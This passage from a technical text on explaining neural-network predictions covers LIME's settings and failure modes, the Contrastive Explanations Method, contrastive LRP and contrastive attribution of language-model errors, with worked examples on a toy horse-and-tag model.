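Here f is the model, x is the input, and g is a surrogate from a family G, such as the linear models. L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω penalises complicated surrogates. In the version above, Ω is 0 for a surrogate with at most K features and infinite for any other. L is a weighted squared loss:

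L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over the altered copies. Each copy appears in it twice, as the text or image z that the model receives and as the list of ones and zeros z′ that the surrogate receives. The weights come from an exponential kernel:

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is a distance between the copy and the original, and σ is the kernel width. A narrow kernel gives almost all the weight to copies with very few features removed.

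Trying every set of K features would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues use the lasso, a form of regression whose penalty sets many coefficients to exactly 0. Features enter the model as the penalty weakens, and the procedure stops once K have entered. An ordinary least-squares fit then sets their coefficients.

In one of their examples, an image network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one. LIME, with K = 10, highlighted the fretboard, which both instruments have, so the mistake was understandable. Each explanation of that network took about ten minutes in 2016. *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) reports 4.4 seconds for a similar network on a modern graphics processor.

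### LIME on the object-and-tag model

The photograph with both a horse and a source tag has two features, so only four copies are possible. Using the horse score instead of the probability makes the result comparable with LRP's. If the squared distance is the number of features switched off, the weights are:

| Copy | Horse score | Weight, very wide kernel | Weight, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse and tag | 5 | 1 | 1 |
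| Horse only | 3 | 1 | 0.37 |
| Tag only | 3 | 1 | 0.37 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 0.14 |

With equal weights, the best linear fit is 0.25 + 2.5o + 2.5t, so the object and the tag both get a relevance of 2.5. This is the average of the tag's effect with the horse visible (2) and without it (3). With σ = 1 both coefficients fall to 2.27, and with σ = 0.5 to 2.02. As σ decreases, they approach 2, which is the effect of removing one feature from the complete photograph.

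*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) shows how the kernel width affects what LIME measures when the surrogate has a constant term and no penalty on its coefficients. If all samples have equal weight, LIME computes the Banzhaf value, which is a feature's average effect over all combinations of the other features. As the kernel width approaches zero, LIME instead measures the effect of removing each feature on its own.

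Unlike LRP's rules, LIME always gives the horse and the tag equal scores, because it uses only the model's outputs. However, its scores need not add up to the prediction. With σ = 1, they add up to 4.54 instead of the predicted 5, and the surrogate's constant term and error account for the difference.

For the object-only model, LIME gives the object a relevance of 3 and the tag a relevance of 0 at every kernel width, so it doesn't falsely flag the tag. But LIME only switches features off, so it can't detect the effect of adding an absent one. If the photograph shows a horse and no tag, the explanation omits the tag, even if adding one would raise the model's score.

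### Choosing which predictions to show

Reading an explanation of every prediction would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues propose submodular pick. It selects a small set of predictions whose explanations cover the important features with little repetition.

It starts by running LIME on every input in a collection. The absolute coefficients form a table W, with a row for each input and a column for each feature. The importance of feature j is the square root of its column's total:

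Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ|)

The coverage of a set of inputs is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of their explanations. The algorithm repeatedly adds the input that increases coverage most, until it reaches the number of explanations the user is willing to read. This greedy method always achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

Suppose LIME explains a spam filter's predictions for three emails. The explanation for email A gives "free" a coefficient of 4 and "prize" a coefficient of 5. The explanation for email B includes only "prize", with a coefficient of 4, and the one for email C includes only "invoice", with a coefficient of 1. The importances are 2 for "free", 3 for "prize" and 1 for "invoice". Email A covers words with a total importance of 5, so the algorithm picks it first. Email B adds no new words, so the algorithm picks C second, despite its small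 coefficient.

This works for text because a word is the same feature in every document. The twelfth superpixel of one photograph does not correspond to the twelfth superpixel of another, so images would need a common description, such as colour histograms. Ribeiro and colleagues left that to future work.

### Superpixels that hide a feature

The surrogate can assign relevance only to the features it receives. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that classifies sepia-toned images as "retro". Covering a superpixel leaves the rest of the image sepia, so no superpixel explains the prediction. The same probably applies to other properties of a whole image, such as its brightness or the noise of a particular camera, any of which could be a spurious feature.

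A poor division into superpixels can also hide a localized feature. If one superpixel covered both the horse and the tag in the invented photograph, LIME would give it a relevance of 5, and nobody could tell that the tag contributed.

*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in a network that sorts scanned documents into types such as invoices and budgets. It compares two common superpixel algorithms, Quickshift and SLIC, with plain grids and with boxes that text-recognition software drew around the writing.

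| Regions | Agreement between runs | R² of surrogate | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 |
| Plain 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 |
| Text boxes plus 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 |

Agreement is the average rank correlation between explanations of the same page from different random samples. R² is the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces, so a perfect imitation scores 1. To compute the insertion score, the researchers started with a black page and restored the regions in order of relevance. The score is higher if the model's confidence recovers early.

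The plain grid gave the most consistent explanations, even though it ignores the layout of a document. The number of regions probably matters more for consistency than whether they match the layout, because 16 coefficients are easier to estimate than several hundred. Telnoff and colleagues instead credit the better results to regions that match the layout.

Many of these documents carry an identification code that predicts their type, and earlier researchers had found that networks rely on it. In a sample of 60 documents, when LIME used text boxes as regions, it ranked the code first in 15. With SLIC, the code was among the top five regions in only 5 of those 15, and in the other 10 its average rank was about 39. The code is small, so SLIC tended to merge it with the surrounding background. To check a result, one can simply run LIME again with a different segmentation. If the most relevant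 area moves, the first result depended on where the region boundaries fell.

### What replaces a removed feature

Ribeiro and colleagues covered removed superpixels with grey, while the standard software fills each one with its own average colour. If that colour resembles the original, or if the outline of the patch reveals the object, the model may still recognise what LIME was meant to remove.

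Lindl and colleagues tried eight replacement colours on a photograph that a network had classified as a band-aid, but LIME never ranked the band-aid as the most important superpixel. They then used an inpainting network, which fills gaps with realistic content based on the surrounding picture. This initially had a similar problem. In a picture of rose hips, the inpainting network redrew the fruit from a few pixels left around the edges. Widening each gap by a few pixels solved this, and LIME ranked the band-aid first.

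The average quality score on 100 images improved from −1.625 to −1.816 (lower is better), but an explanation took about 12 seconds instead of 4.4, and rankings agreed slightly less between runs (0.852 against 0.889, where 1 is complete agreement). The score is better when the relevant area fits into a small crop that the network still classifies confidently, so it favours compact objects and might penalise a correct explanation that highlights scattered features.

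Replacing parts of an input can also push a model towards one particular class, which researchers call missingness bias. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a network correctly classified as "tumor". Blacking out irrelevant parts of the scan changed the answer to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. LIME would give those irrelevant parts credit for the diagnosis.

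The Kullback–Leibler divergence can measure the bias introduced by altering inputs. It compares how often the model predicts each class on complete and on altered inputs. Suppose a model with two classes predicts "tumor" for 50% of complete scans but only 10% of altered ones. The divergence is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.37. It would be 0 if the proportions stayed the same. Anyone who uses LIME can run this check, since it requires only the model's predictions.

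Other researchers have reduced the bias by retraining the model on altered inputs or changing its architecture. Sridhar and colleagues leave the model as it is and train a small linear correction of its logits, so that the prediction on an altered input matches the prediction on the complete one. This often worked better than retraining, although retraining did better on the brain scans. LIME then explains the corrected model rather than the original. The correction is also trained to restore the original prediction after any removal, even of a feature the model really used, so it could conceivably hide some of the model's reliance on that feature.

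### Kernel width

A kernel that is too wide makes the surrogate describe the model's behaviour far from the input. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) tested LIME on tables of numbers, for which the default width is ¾√n with n features. With a naive Bayes classifier and a wine dataset of 13 features, the surrogate's typical error in predicting the classifier's probability was 0.009 at a width of 0.1 and 0.652 at the default width of about 2.7. The error at the default width is worse than that of a surrogate that always answers 50%, which could never be wrong by more than 0.5.

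If the kernel is too narrow, almost all copies get negligible weight. In the object-and-tag model with σ = 0.25, a copy without the tag has a weight of about one ten-millionth. The standard software fits its surrogate by ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. When the weights are this small, the penalty dominates the fit, and both coefficients end up near 0 instead of 2. *GLIME* (2023) identifies this as a cause of LIME's instability and proposes sampling copies close to the input from the start, which removes the need for tiny weights.

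As *OptiLIME* (2020) describes, widening the kernel makes explanations more stable but worsens the surrogate's fit. The paper's software searches for a width that balances the two. According to *BayLIME* (2020), there is no effective way to find the best width, and changing it can reverse an explanation. Warning signs are a poor fit when the kernel is wide, and coefficients that are close to 0 or vary between runs when it is narrow.

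### Number of samples and number of features

LIME chooses its copies at random, so a second run can give a different explanation, though the differences shrink with more samples. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) proves that the coefficients for an image settle around a fixed limit and gives a formula for it. That limit still depends on the superpixels, the replacement colour and the kernel, so an explanation can be wrong even when every run agrees.

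Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, found that LIME's explanations on eight tabular datasets were almost identical from run to run, with an average similarity of at least 0.98 out of 1, but the surrogate's R² ranged from 0.24 to 0.89. Explanations can be stable despite a poor fit because a straight line is easy to estimate consistently even where the model is strongly curved.

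The number of features K has a more obvious effect. If K is 1 in the object-and-tag model, the object and the tag tie, so the explanation shows one of them at random, and half the time a user would see only the horse. Increasing K reveals whether a feature with a similar coefficient was just below the cut-off, but long lists are harder to read. Ribeiro and colleagues used a constant K in each experiment and did not study how to choose it.

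### How well the surrogate imitates the model

Ribeiro and colleagues tested how faithful LIME's explanations are on models whose workings they knew. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify reviews of books and DVDs as positive or negative, and limited each model to at most ten words for any one review. LIME, which also listed ten words, found more than 90% of the words the models used. A method that removed one word at a time did much worse on the decision trees, because removing a single word often did not change their output.

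These conditions were favourable to LIME because the models were simple, a missing word is normal in a review, and there were no superpixels or replacement colours to choose. The test also measured only recall, so if a model used six words, LIME could list those six plus four irrelevant ones and still get a perfect score.

In a second simulation, they added ten artificial words that were twice as common in one class as in the other during training and validation, but equally common in both classes in the final test. They then trained pairs of random forests whose validation accuracies were almost equal but whose test accuracies differed by at least five percentage points. A simulated user read some of each model's explanations and chose the model that relied less on any artificial words in them. The user chose the better model more often with LIME than with the word-removal method, especially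 when submodular pick selected the explanations. However, the simulated user recognised every artificial word it saw, which a real user might not.

Later results on more complicated models are less encouraging. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) notes that LIME's coefficients are meaningful only if the surrogate approximates the model well. In *ABLE*, Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025) measured the fit for 18 neural networks trained on tabular data. The average R² was 0.502, but for one network that predicts types of forest cover it was 0.026, so the surrogate explained almost none of the variation in that network's predictions. They also added slight noise to each input and compared the five most important features before and after. The overlap (shared features divided by the features on either list) averaged 0.878 but was only 0.311 for the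 forest-cover network.

A surrogate can fit well on average but poorly close to the point it is meant to explain. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, fitted surrogates around 50 points near a network's decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. The mean squared error was 0.109 close to the explained point and 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood. Only 4.3% of the test samples were that close, so they barely affected the average. Burger fitted these surrogates directly instead of running LIME, whose distance weights might have narrowed the gap.

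LIME can also credit a feature that had no effect on the prediction. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) gives the example of a model that uses features 1 and 2 when feature 6 is negative, and features 3 and 4 when it is positive. For an input with a negative feature 6, features 3 and 4 are irrelevant. But feature 6 is positive in some of the altered copies LIME makes of the input, and for those copies the model uses features 3 and 4. Because the surrogate is fitted to all the copies, it can credit features 3 and 4 even if all the features are statistically independent.

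*Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) classifies the many proposed improvements to LIME by the problem they address and the step they change. Some recent versions replace the linear surrogate. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos use a decision tree with gradual instead of abrupt splits, which raised R² from 0.297 to 0.960 on California house prices. On another set of house prices, the linear surrogate was better (R² of 0.865 against 0.713), and for images of digits the tree's explanations varied noticeably more between runs.

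Shrestha and colleagues combine a piecewise linear surrogate with samples drawn close to the input. This reduced the error by 64.8% on average compared with LIME. An older method that samples in the same way but keeps a linear surrogate reduced it by 47%, so most of the gain seems to come from better sampling.

Khadka and colleagues look for pairs of very similar inputs on opposite sides of the decision boundary and fit the surrogate to those pairs. The versions of their method had average R² scores from 0.831 to 0.906, compared with 0.502 for LIME. The comparison is not entirely fair, because they tested each method on samples from its own neighbourhood, and a model is easier to imitate in a smaller neighbourhood.

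### Features that depend on each other

Switching features on and off independently produces combinations that may never occur. In breast-cancer data, for example, the radius and perimeter of cells are almost perfectly correlated. When Burger varied them independently, 66.4% of the samples were unusual compared with real cells. Preserving the correlation reduced this to 11.7%. But preserving correlations did not prevent impossible values. In census data, about 73% of the samples violated a physical limit with either method, mostly because they contained negative capital gains or losses.

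Burger also tested how such samples affect LIME's explanations, using 250 predictions by a random forest trained on six census features. Drawing a new sample of real records changed the most important feature in 8% of cases. Shuffling the values to break the relationships between features changed it in 16% to 20%. The surrogates' error stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066, so a measure of fit would not have revealed these changes.

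LIME's own sampling method gave a different top feature from the method based on real records in 90% of cases, and its error was more than twice as large. Burger does not attribute this result to dependent features alone, because LIME's method differs from the others in several ways, including how far its samples are from the input.

### A good imitation of a bad model

A close fit between surrogate and model is evidence only that the explanation matches the model. Burger points out that a surrogate may reproduce the model's errors and spurious relationships, because it is fitted to the model's outputs rather than the correct answers. With equal weights, the surrogate for the object-and-tag model has an R² of 0.98 and correctly gives the tag as much relevance as the horse, because the model relies on both equally.

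LIME is useful for finding spurious features because its surrogate approximates what the model does, whether or not that is sensible. It listed "Posting" for the newsgroups classifier and highlighted snow for a model that told wolves from huskies by the background, because those models did respond to these features. A surrogate that left them out would look more sensible but approximate the model less accurately. A strange explanation is therefore a reason to suspect the model if the surrogate fits well, but an explanation with an R² of 0.026 provides almost no information about the model.

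## Finding contrastive explanations

LRP and LIME explain one class score at a time. Someone who asks why a network predicted "horse" often has an alternative in mind, such as "car", and wants to know what made the difference. A contrastive explanation answers "why P rather than Q?", where P is the actual prediction and Q is the alternative, called the foil.

According to Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025), in *Why this and not that?*, the philosopher Peter Lipton argued in 1990 that an answer to "Why P rather than Q?" should contrast the causes of P with the absence of corresponding causes of Q. *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) gives the example of explaining why an object is a teapot rather than a vase. Mentioning the spout may be enough, though it does not fully explain what makes something a teapot. The answer also depends on the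 foil, Q, because a spout does not distinguish a teapot from a watering can.

Two kinds of algorithms implement this idea. One kind searches for small sets of features that keep or change the predicted class. The other divides the difference between two class scores among the features.

### Pertinent positives and pertinent negatives

The Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM) of Dhurandhar and colleagues searches for two kinds of feature sets, called pertinent positives and pertinent negatives. Both terms come from medicine. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever, but no sputum or chills, probably has flu rather than pneumonia. The cough, cold and fever are pertinent positives because their presence is enough for the diagnosis. The sputum and chills are pertinent negatives because adding them would change the diagnosis to pneumonia.

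CEM requires a definition of when a feature is absent. In pictures of white digits on a black background, a black pixel counts as absent and any brighter pixel as present. For colour photographs, Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest treating the median or most common pixel value as absent. This choice affects the result much as the replacement value does in LIME.

To find a pertinent negative for an input x, CEM looks for an addition δ that solves this problem:

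minimise c · f_neg(δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x + δ − AE(x + δ)‖₂²

The first term is a hinge loss, which measures how far the network still is from changing its mind:

f_neg(δ) = max(s_P(x + δ) − s_Q(x + δ), −κ)

Here s_P is the score of the original class and s_Q is the highest score of any other class. If the original class leads by 2 points, the loss is 2. The loss falls as the other class catches up, and it stops falling at −κ. With κ = 0, pushing the other class further ahead after the scores are level doesn't reduce the loss, while a larger κ requires a clearer change of class. CEM, rather than the user, selects Q, and it selects the class it can reach with the smallest change.

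The next two terms keep the addition small. ‖δ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes, and penalising it makes the solution sparse by setting many of them to exactly 0. ‖δ‖₂² is the sum of the squared changes, and penalising it discourages large changes to individual features. Statisticians call this combination an elastic net.

The last term uses an autoencoder (AE), a network trained to compress ordinary inputs and reconstruct them. It reconstructs unusual inputs badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests that x + δ is unlike real data. Dhurandhar and colleagues used this term only for digits, because they had too few brain scans to train an autoencoder and considered every combination of invoice features reasonable.

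For a pertinent positive, δ is the part of the input that remains after everything else has become absent:

minimise c · f_pos(δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖δ − AE(δ)‖₂²

f_pos(δ) = max(s_Q(δ) − s_P(δ), −κ)

The loss is now lower when the network predicts the original class. The network takes only δ as input, so the solution is a small part of the original input that still gets the same prediction.

### The search procedure

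CEM solves both problems with a method called projected FISTA (fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm). For a pertinent negative, it works as follows:

1. Start with δ = 0, which adds nothing.
2. Calculate the gradient of every term except the sparsity penalty, and change δ slightly in the direction that lowers their total.
3. Move each entry of δ towards 0 by β, and set it to exactly 0 if it was no larger than β. With β = 0.1, a value of 0.25 becomes 0.15 and a value of 0.04 becomes 0.
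4. Clip the entries to the permitted range, so that the method can only add to the input.
5. Move a little further in the direction of the latest change, which speeds up the search, and return to step 2.

Dhurandhar and colleagues ran 1,000 of these iterations for each value of c, which weights the class change. They began with c = 0.1 and adjusted it over nine searches, multiplying it by 10 whenever a search failed to change the class. From the candidates that met the class condition, they chose the one with the smallest elastic-net penalty.

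CEM needs more access to the model than LIME does because it uses gradients. In *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations*, Artelt and Hammer (2020) mention a later version of CEM that estimates the gradients from the model's outputs. They also warn that CEM's explanations can be very sensitive to the penalties, and that the method isn't guaranteed to find the best solution.

### Negative relevance and counterfactual explanations

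A feature with negative relevance is present in the input and counts against the prediction, whereas a pertinent negative is absent from the input, and its absence supports the prediction. Dhurandhar and colleagues show both for a handwritten 4. LRP gave negative relevance to a small curve at the upper left that made the digit look less like a 4. CEM's pertinent negative was a missing horizontal line that would have turned the 4 into a 9.

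They argue that people who ask why an input belongs to a class want evidence for that class, so negative relevance is secondary. That may be true of someone who wants a decision justified, but a developer looking for faults also needs to know which features pushed the score in the wrong direction.

Pertinent negatives are closely related to counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation is a changed input, as close as possible to the original, that receives a different prediction. For a rejected loan application, it might be the same application with a higher income. Artelt and Hammer show that one can compute a pertinent negative by finding a counterfactual x′ = x + δ:

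minimise ‖x′ − x‖₁ subject to the model predicting Q for x′

Their version allows any change and requires the user to name Q. CEM allows only additions, so its pertinent negatives could not remove a source tag from a photograph, as a counterfactual could.

CEM adapts its search from methods for producing adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. Without the autoencoder or some other check on realism, a pertinent negative might be a faint pattern of pixels that changes the predicted class but means nothing to a person.

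### CEM on the object-and-tag model

Suppose each feature of the object-and-tag model must be either fully present or fully absent. In the photograph with both a horse and a tag, either feature alone is enough for the model to predict "horse", so each is a pertinent positive, and both have the same penalty. If CEM returns the horse, the user sees a sensible explanation that leaves out the tag, although the model relies on both features equally.

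A pertinent negative wouldn't reveal the problem either, because there is nothing left to add to this photograph. In the photograph with only a horse, adding the tag raises the horse score, so the class stays the same. No prediction of "horse" in this model has a pertinent negative, although Dhurandhar and colleagues write that pertinent positives and negatives almost always exist.

The photograph with neither feature is more informative. The model predicts "car", and adding the tag raises the horse score from 0 to 3, which changes the prediction. The tag is therefore a pertinent negative for "car". This is direct evidence that the tag alone is enough to trigger "horse". Neither the basic LRP rule nor LIME would reveal this in a photograph without a tag. Adding the horse also changes the class, with the same sparsity penalty in this tiny model. In a real photograph, a few lines of text would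 probably take up fewer pixels than a horse, so the penalty would be lower for the tag.

The pertinent positive for "car" is empty because the model predicts "car" even when every feature is absent. Artelt and Hammer point out that this happens whenever a blank input belongs to the predicted class. They suggest giving only the pertinent negative in such cases, or requiring some features to stay in the pertinent positive.

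The actual method also allows features to be partly present, which changes the result. With the published setting of β = 0.1, the pertinent positive that minimizes the objective for the photograph with both features consists of about 0.58 of the horse and 0.37 of the tag. The explanation includes the tag because the squared penalty is smaller for two moderate values than for one large value. One feature alone minimizes the objective only if β is above about 3.3, so a stronger preference for short explanations can hide the spurious feature.

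Searching for removals would avoid this problem. Geibinger and colleagues explain that, in general, every minimal set of features that guarantees a class shares at least one feature with every minimal set whose alteration changes the class. In the photograph with both features, the horse and the tag each guarantee "horse" on their own, so any set whose alteration changes the class must contain both. Searching for the smallest removal that turns "horse" into "car" would reveal the tag, but CEM does not search for this.

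Artelt and Hammer's experiments suggest that a pertinent positive can leave out most features. They explained logistic regression models on four standard datasets with 4 to 30 features, after shifting the data so that 0 meant an average value. In all four datasets, the pertinent positives contained just one feature. On images of digits, the sparsest ones often had very few pixels or none. Requiring the result to resemble the training data produced recognisable digits, but they included more than the model needed.

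### How CEM compared with LRP and LIME

Dhurandhar and colleagues compared the three methods on digits, invoices and brain scans. The digit network had a test accuracy of 99.4%, and they judged the explanations of its predictions by eye. For a picture of a 3, CEM highlighted a part of the digit that was enough for the network to classify it as a 3, and a missing short line at the top that would have made it a 5. LRP's positive relevance mostly agreed with the pertinent positives, while LIME highlighted most of each digit because its superpixels were large.

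The autoencoder made CEM's highlighted strokes thicker and easier to recognise. But the network had already assigned the same class to the thinner versions, so the extra pixels only helped the reader.

For the second comparison, they trained a network to sort a company's invoices into low, medium and high risk, with 91.6% accuracy. Its inputs included whether the supplier was registered with the company and whether the goods were of a risky type. For one medium-risk invoice, both features were pertinent positives. The pertinent negative was the supplier's absence from government lists of forbidden businesses, since appearing on one would have raised the risk to high.

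Experts examined explanations for 45 invoices, 15 from each class, and judged whether the highlighted features were suitable grounds for the classification. They accepted 90.3% of CEM's pertinent positives, compared with 88.2% of LRP's explanations and 86.6% of LIME's. They also accepted 94.7% of CEM's pertinent negatives, which have no counterpart in LRP or LIME.

The lead over LRP is 2.1 percentage points, or slightly less than one invoice out of 45. Neither 90.3% nor 88.2% corresponds to a whole number of invoices, so the figures may be averages over several experts. LRP and LIME do not calculate pertinent positives, so Dhurandhar and colleagues compared against the features that each method marked as positively relevant. A list of everything that supported a decision could be accurate without being a minimal set, which a pertinent positive is meant to be.

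Expert approval has the same weakness as a localisation test. If the network relied on a spurious feature, experts would probably prefer an explanation that left that feature out to a faithful one.

The third comparison used a network that classified people as autistic or not from the connections between 200 brain regions. The data covered 293 people, and the network's accuracy was about 61%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Dhurandhar and colleagues explained ten predictions, five for each class. They left out LIME because they could not divide the data into sensible superpixels.

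For four of the five people classified as autistic, CEM's pertinent positives mostly involved the brain's visual network. LRP assigned positive relevance to that network for two of the five. For the five people classified as typical, both methods highlighted the default mode network, a group of regions involved in resting activity. Dhurandhar and colleagues took CEM's better agreement with earlier research on autism as evidence that it was the better method. But the difference is only two people, and the classifier is wrong in almost 40% of cases, so it may well use connections that have little to do with autism. If it does, a faithful explanation would disagree with the earlier research.

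In all three datasets, every pertinent positive kept the class and every pertinent negative changed it. CEM accepts a candidate only if it meets the class condition, so any solution it returns will pass this test. The 100% success rate therefore shows that the search always found an acceptable candidate, but not that it found all the features that mattered or the smallest set.

### Contrastive LRP

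A contrastive method can also explain the difference between two scores instead of searching for changed inputs. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (Gu, Yang and Tresp, 2018) introduces a version of LRP that does this, developed after finding that ordinary LRP heatmaps did not distinguish between classes. In photographs containing zebras and elephants, LRP produced almost the same heatmap for both classes, highlighting both animals. These heatmaps were computed with the positive-only rule in all layers except the input layer, so other rules may not have the problem to the same extent.

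Their method, contrastive LRP, subtracts one heatmap from another. It first applies LRP to the score for "zebra". It then constructs an opposite class, "not zebra", gives it the same score and applies LRP again. The final relevance of each pixel is:

R_contrast = max(0, R_zebra − R_not zebra)

Gu and colleagues constructed the opposite class in two ways. One spreads the zebra score equally over all the other classes, and the other reverses the signs of the weights leading to the zebra output. The zebra heatmap and the opposite-class heatmap start from the same score, and LRP conserves relevance, so they can be subtracted without rescaling.

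Suppose the zebra heatmap gives 5 points to the zebra, 2 to the grass and 3 to the elephant, and the other heatmap gives them 3, 2 and 5. The differences are 2, 0 and −2. The last step replaces the negative value with 0, so only the zebra is highlighted. The grass disappears because it supported both sides equally. The remaining scores no longer add up to the zebra score, so contrastive LRP loses the conservation property that made the subtraction convenient.

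Gu and colleagues tested the heatmaps on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They covered a patch of 9 × 9 pixels around the most relevant point and measured how far the score of the correct class fell:

| Method | AlexNet | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random patch | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive LRP, all other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Contrastive LRP, reversed weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |
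| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |

Contrastive LRP was clearly better than LRP in AlexNet but only slightly better in VGG16, a deeper network. Guided backpropagation, an older gradient-based method, did best in VGG16 even though its heatmaps are known to distinguish poorly between classes. The test is not ideal for a contrastive method, because it measures the score of one class instead of the difference between two classes' scores. Contrastive LRP was also consistently better than LRP at placing relevance inside a box around the labelled object. However, Gu and colleagues acknowledge that it still gives similar heatmaps for similar classes.

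### Choosing what to subtract

Explaining a single score can be misleading. Suppose we add 4t to both the horse score and the car score in the object-and-tag model. The difference between the scores stays the same for every photograph, and so do the predictions and probabilities. But in the photograph with both features, the basic LRP rule now gives the tag a relevance of 6 for "horse" instead of 2. If we instead explain the horse score minus the car score, the tag gets a relevance of 2 both before and after the change. Wang and Wang use a general form of this argument in *Why Not Other Classes?* to show that relevance for one logit does not necessarily explain the classification.

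With more than two classes, we must choose which ones to subtract. Wang and Wang criticise contrastive LRP for weighting all the other classes equally. In a network that recognises 200 bird species, each of the other species has a weight of only 1/199, so the one plausible alternative has almost no influence and the subtraction barely changes the heatmap. Subtracting only the highest-scoring alternative ignores a third species that may be nearly as likely.

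They propose weighting each rival by its probability among the remaining classes. If Rₛ(i) is the relevance of feature i for class s, the contrastive relevance for class P is:

Rᵢ = R_P(i) − Σₛ αₛRₛ(i)

The sum runs over all classes except P, and the weights αₛ come from a softmax over their logits. If the other classes are raven, with a probability of 18%, and shrike, with 2%, their weights are 0.9 and 0.1. For gradient-based methods, this gives the same scores, up to a common factor, as explaining the probability of P directly. A probability depends on the other classes too, which is awkward when explaining one class but useful here because it includes the competition between classes.

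Wang and Wang tested the weighting on Grad-CAM, a method that produces coarse heatmaps from a network's last convolutional layer. They took bird photographs for which the network considered two species plausible and blurred everything except the areas with positive relevance for the second species. On average, this raised the second species' share of the two species' combined probability from 29% to 41% with the original heatmaps and to 78% with the weighted ones. A large improvement was likely, since the test measures almost the same quantity that the weighted method explains, but the original heatmaps still separated the two species surprisingly poorly. Keeping only the areas to which the original heatmaps gave negative relevance raised the share to 42%, slightly more than keeping the positive ones.

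### Contrasting concepts

A heatmap can show that two dog breeds differ around the head without showing how they differ. In *Contrastive Concept Importance*, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) therefore explain score differences in terms of concepts, meaning recurring patterns in a network's internal values. They extract ten concepts for each class from the layer before the output and illustrate them with crops from photographs. They then divide the difference between two logits among the concepts using integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual input.

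One example is a network that often confuses beagles with English foxhounds. Some concepts that were important for "beagle" raised the scores for both breeds, probably because they represented features common to hounds, so their effects partly cancelled in the comparison. One concept extracted from beagle photographs even favoured "foxhound". The network confused beagles with Rhodesian ridgebacks less often, and when the ridgeback was the foil, more of the concepts clearly supported "beagle".

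Across 202 pairs of classes, removing the two highest-ranked concepts changed the difference between the scores more than removing random ones. The contrastive ranking's advantage over a non-contrastive one was clearest for concepts that supported the foil. Visser and colleagues advise caution about the size of the scores, because the concepts reconstruct the network's internal values only approximately. Each class also has its own concepts, so there is no common list for comparing all classes.

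Contrastive explanations in terms of concepts can be long. *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* describes a method that compares a teapot photograph with the most similar vase photograph. It ranks 512 internal features with an extension of LRP, then lists the features found in only one of the two photographs. When the method used only the strongest features, which together account for a quarter of the relevance, the median explanation had 17 entries. With the weakest features that make up a quarter of the relevance, the median was about 100, because it takes many weak features to reach the same total.

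### Explaining the mistakes of language models

A language model gives a logit to every token it could write next, so a mistake has a natural foil: the token that it should have written. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, used this to investigate failures of small models, with at most 8 billion parameters, on four common benchmarks. Their method has four steps:

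1. Four other language models each identify the first wrong token in an answer, and people check the cases in which at least two agree.
2. The researchers look for an alternative token that would put the answer back on course, starting with the model's own ten highest-scoring tokens.
3. They keep the pair only if the wrong token's logit is more than 1 above the alternative's, which makes it at least 2.7 times as probable.
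4. AttnLRP divides the difference between the two logits among the input tokens. Positive relevance marks tokens that favoured the mistake, and negative relevance marks tokens that favoured the alternative.

Most failures did not yield a usable pair:

| Benchmark | Type of task | Failures | Usable pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following instructions | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | multi-step tasks with software tools | 300 | 17.0% |
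| MATH | mathematics | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | programming | 270 | 19.6% |

On IFEval and GAIA2, the researchers excluded about two thirds of the failures because they could find no alternative token that repaired the answer. On EvalPlus, they could not identify the first wrong token in 43.3% of cases. The findings therefore apply to mistakes that a single different token would have corrected, which may be easier to explain than the rest.

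In one IFEval case, a user asked for a travel plan in Shakespearean style without any commas, and the model soon wrote a comma. The foil was the word "and". The word "commas" in the instruction received the expected negative relevance in a larger model, but not in the smallest one. Tan and colleagues call the smallest model's pattern underweighting a relevant token, and it was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks. In the opposite pattern, an irrelevant token received too much relevance. In a programming task, for example, the model started a range of numbers with the variable "a" instead of the smaller of two variables, and an earlier "(a" in the prompt received high relevance.

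Heatmaps of input tokens seemed to explain most of the usable cases on three benchmarks, but they were much less successful on MATH. When a heatmap didn't explain a mistake, Tan and colleagues traced relevance between the model's internal layers, which helped in some cases but left many mathematical mistakes unexplained. In one, the model had to continue the decimal expansion of 1.0175²⁰ and chose 0 instead of 1. The error probably arose in the calculation, so no word in the prompt could account for it.

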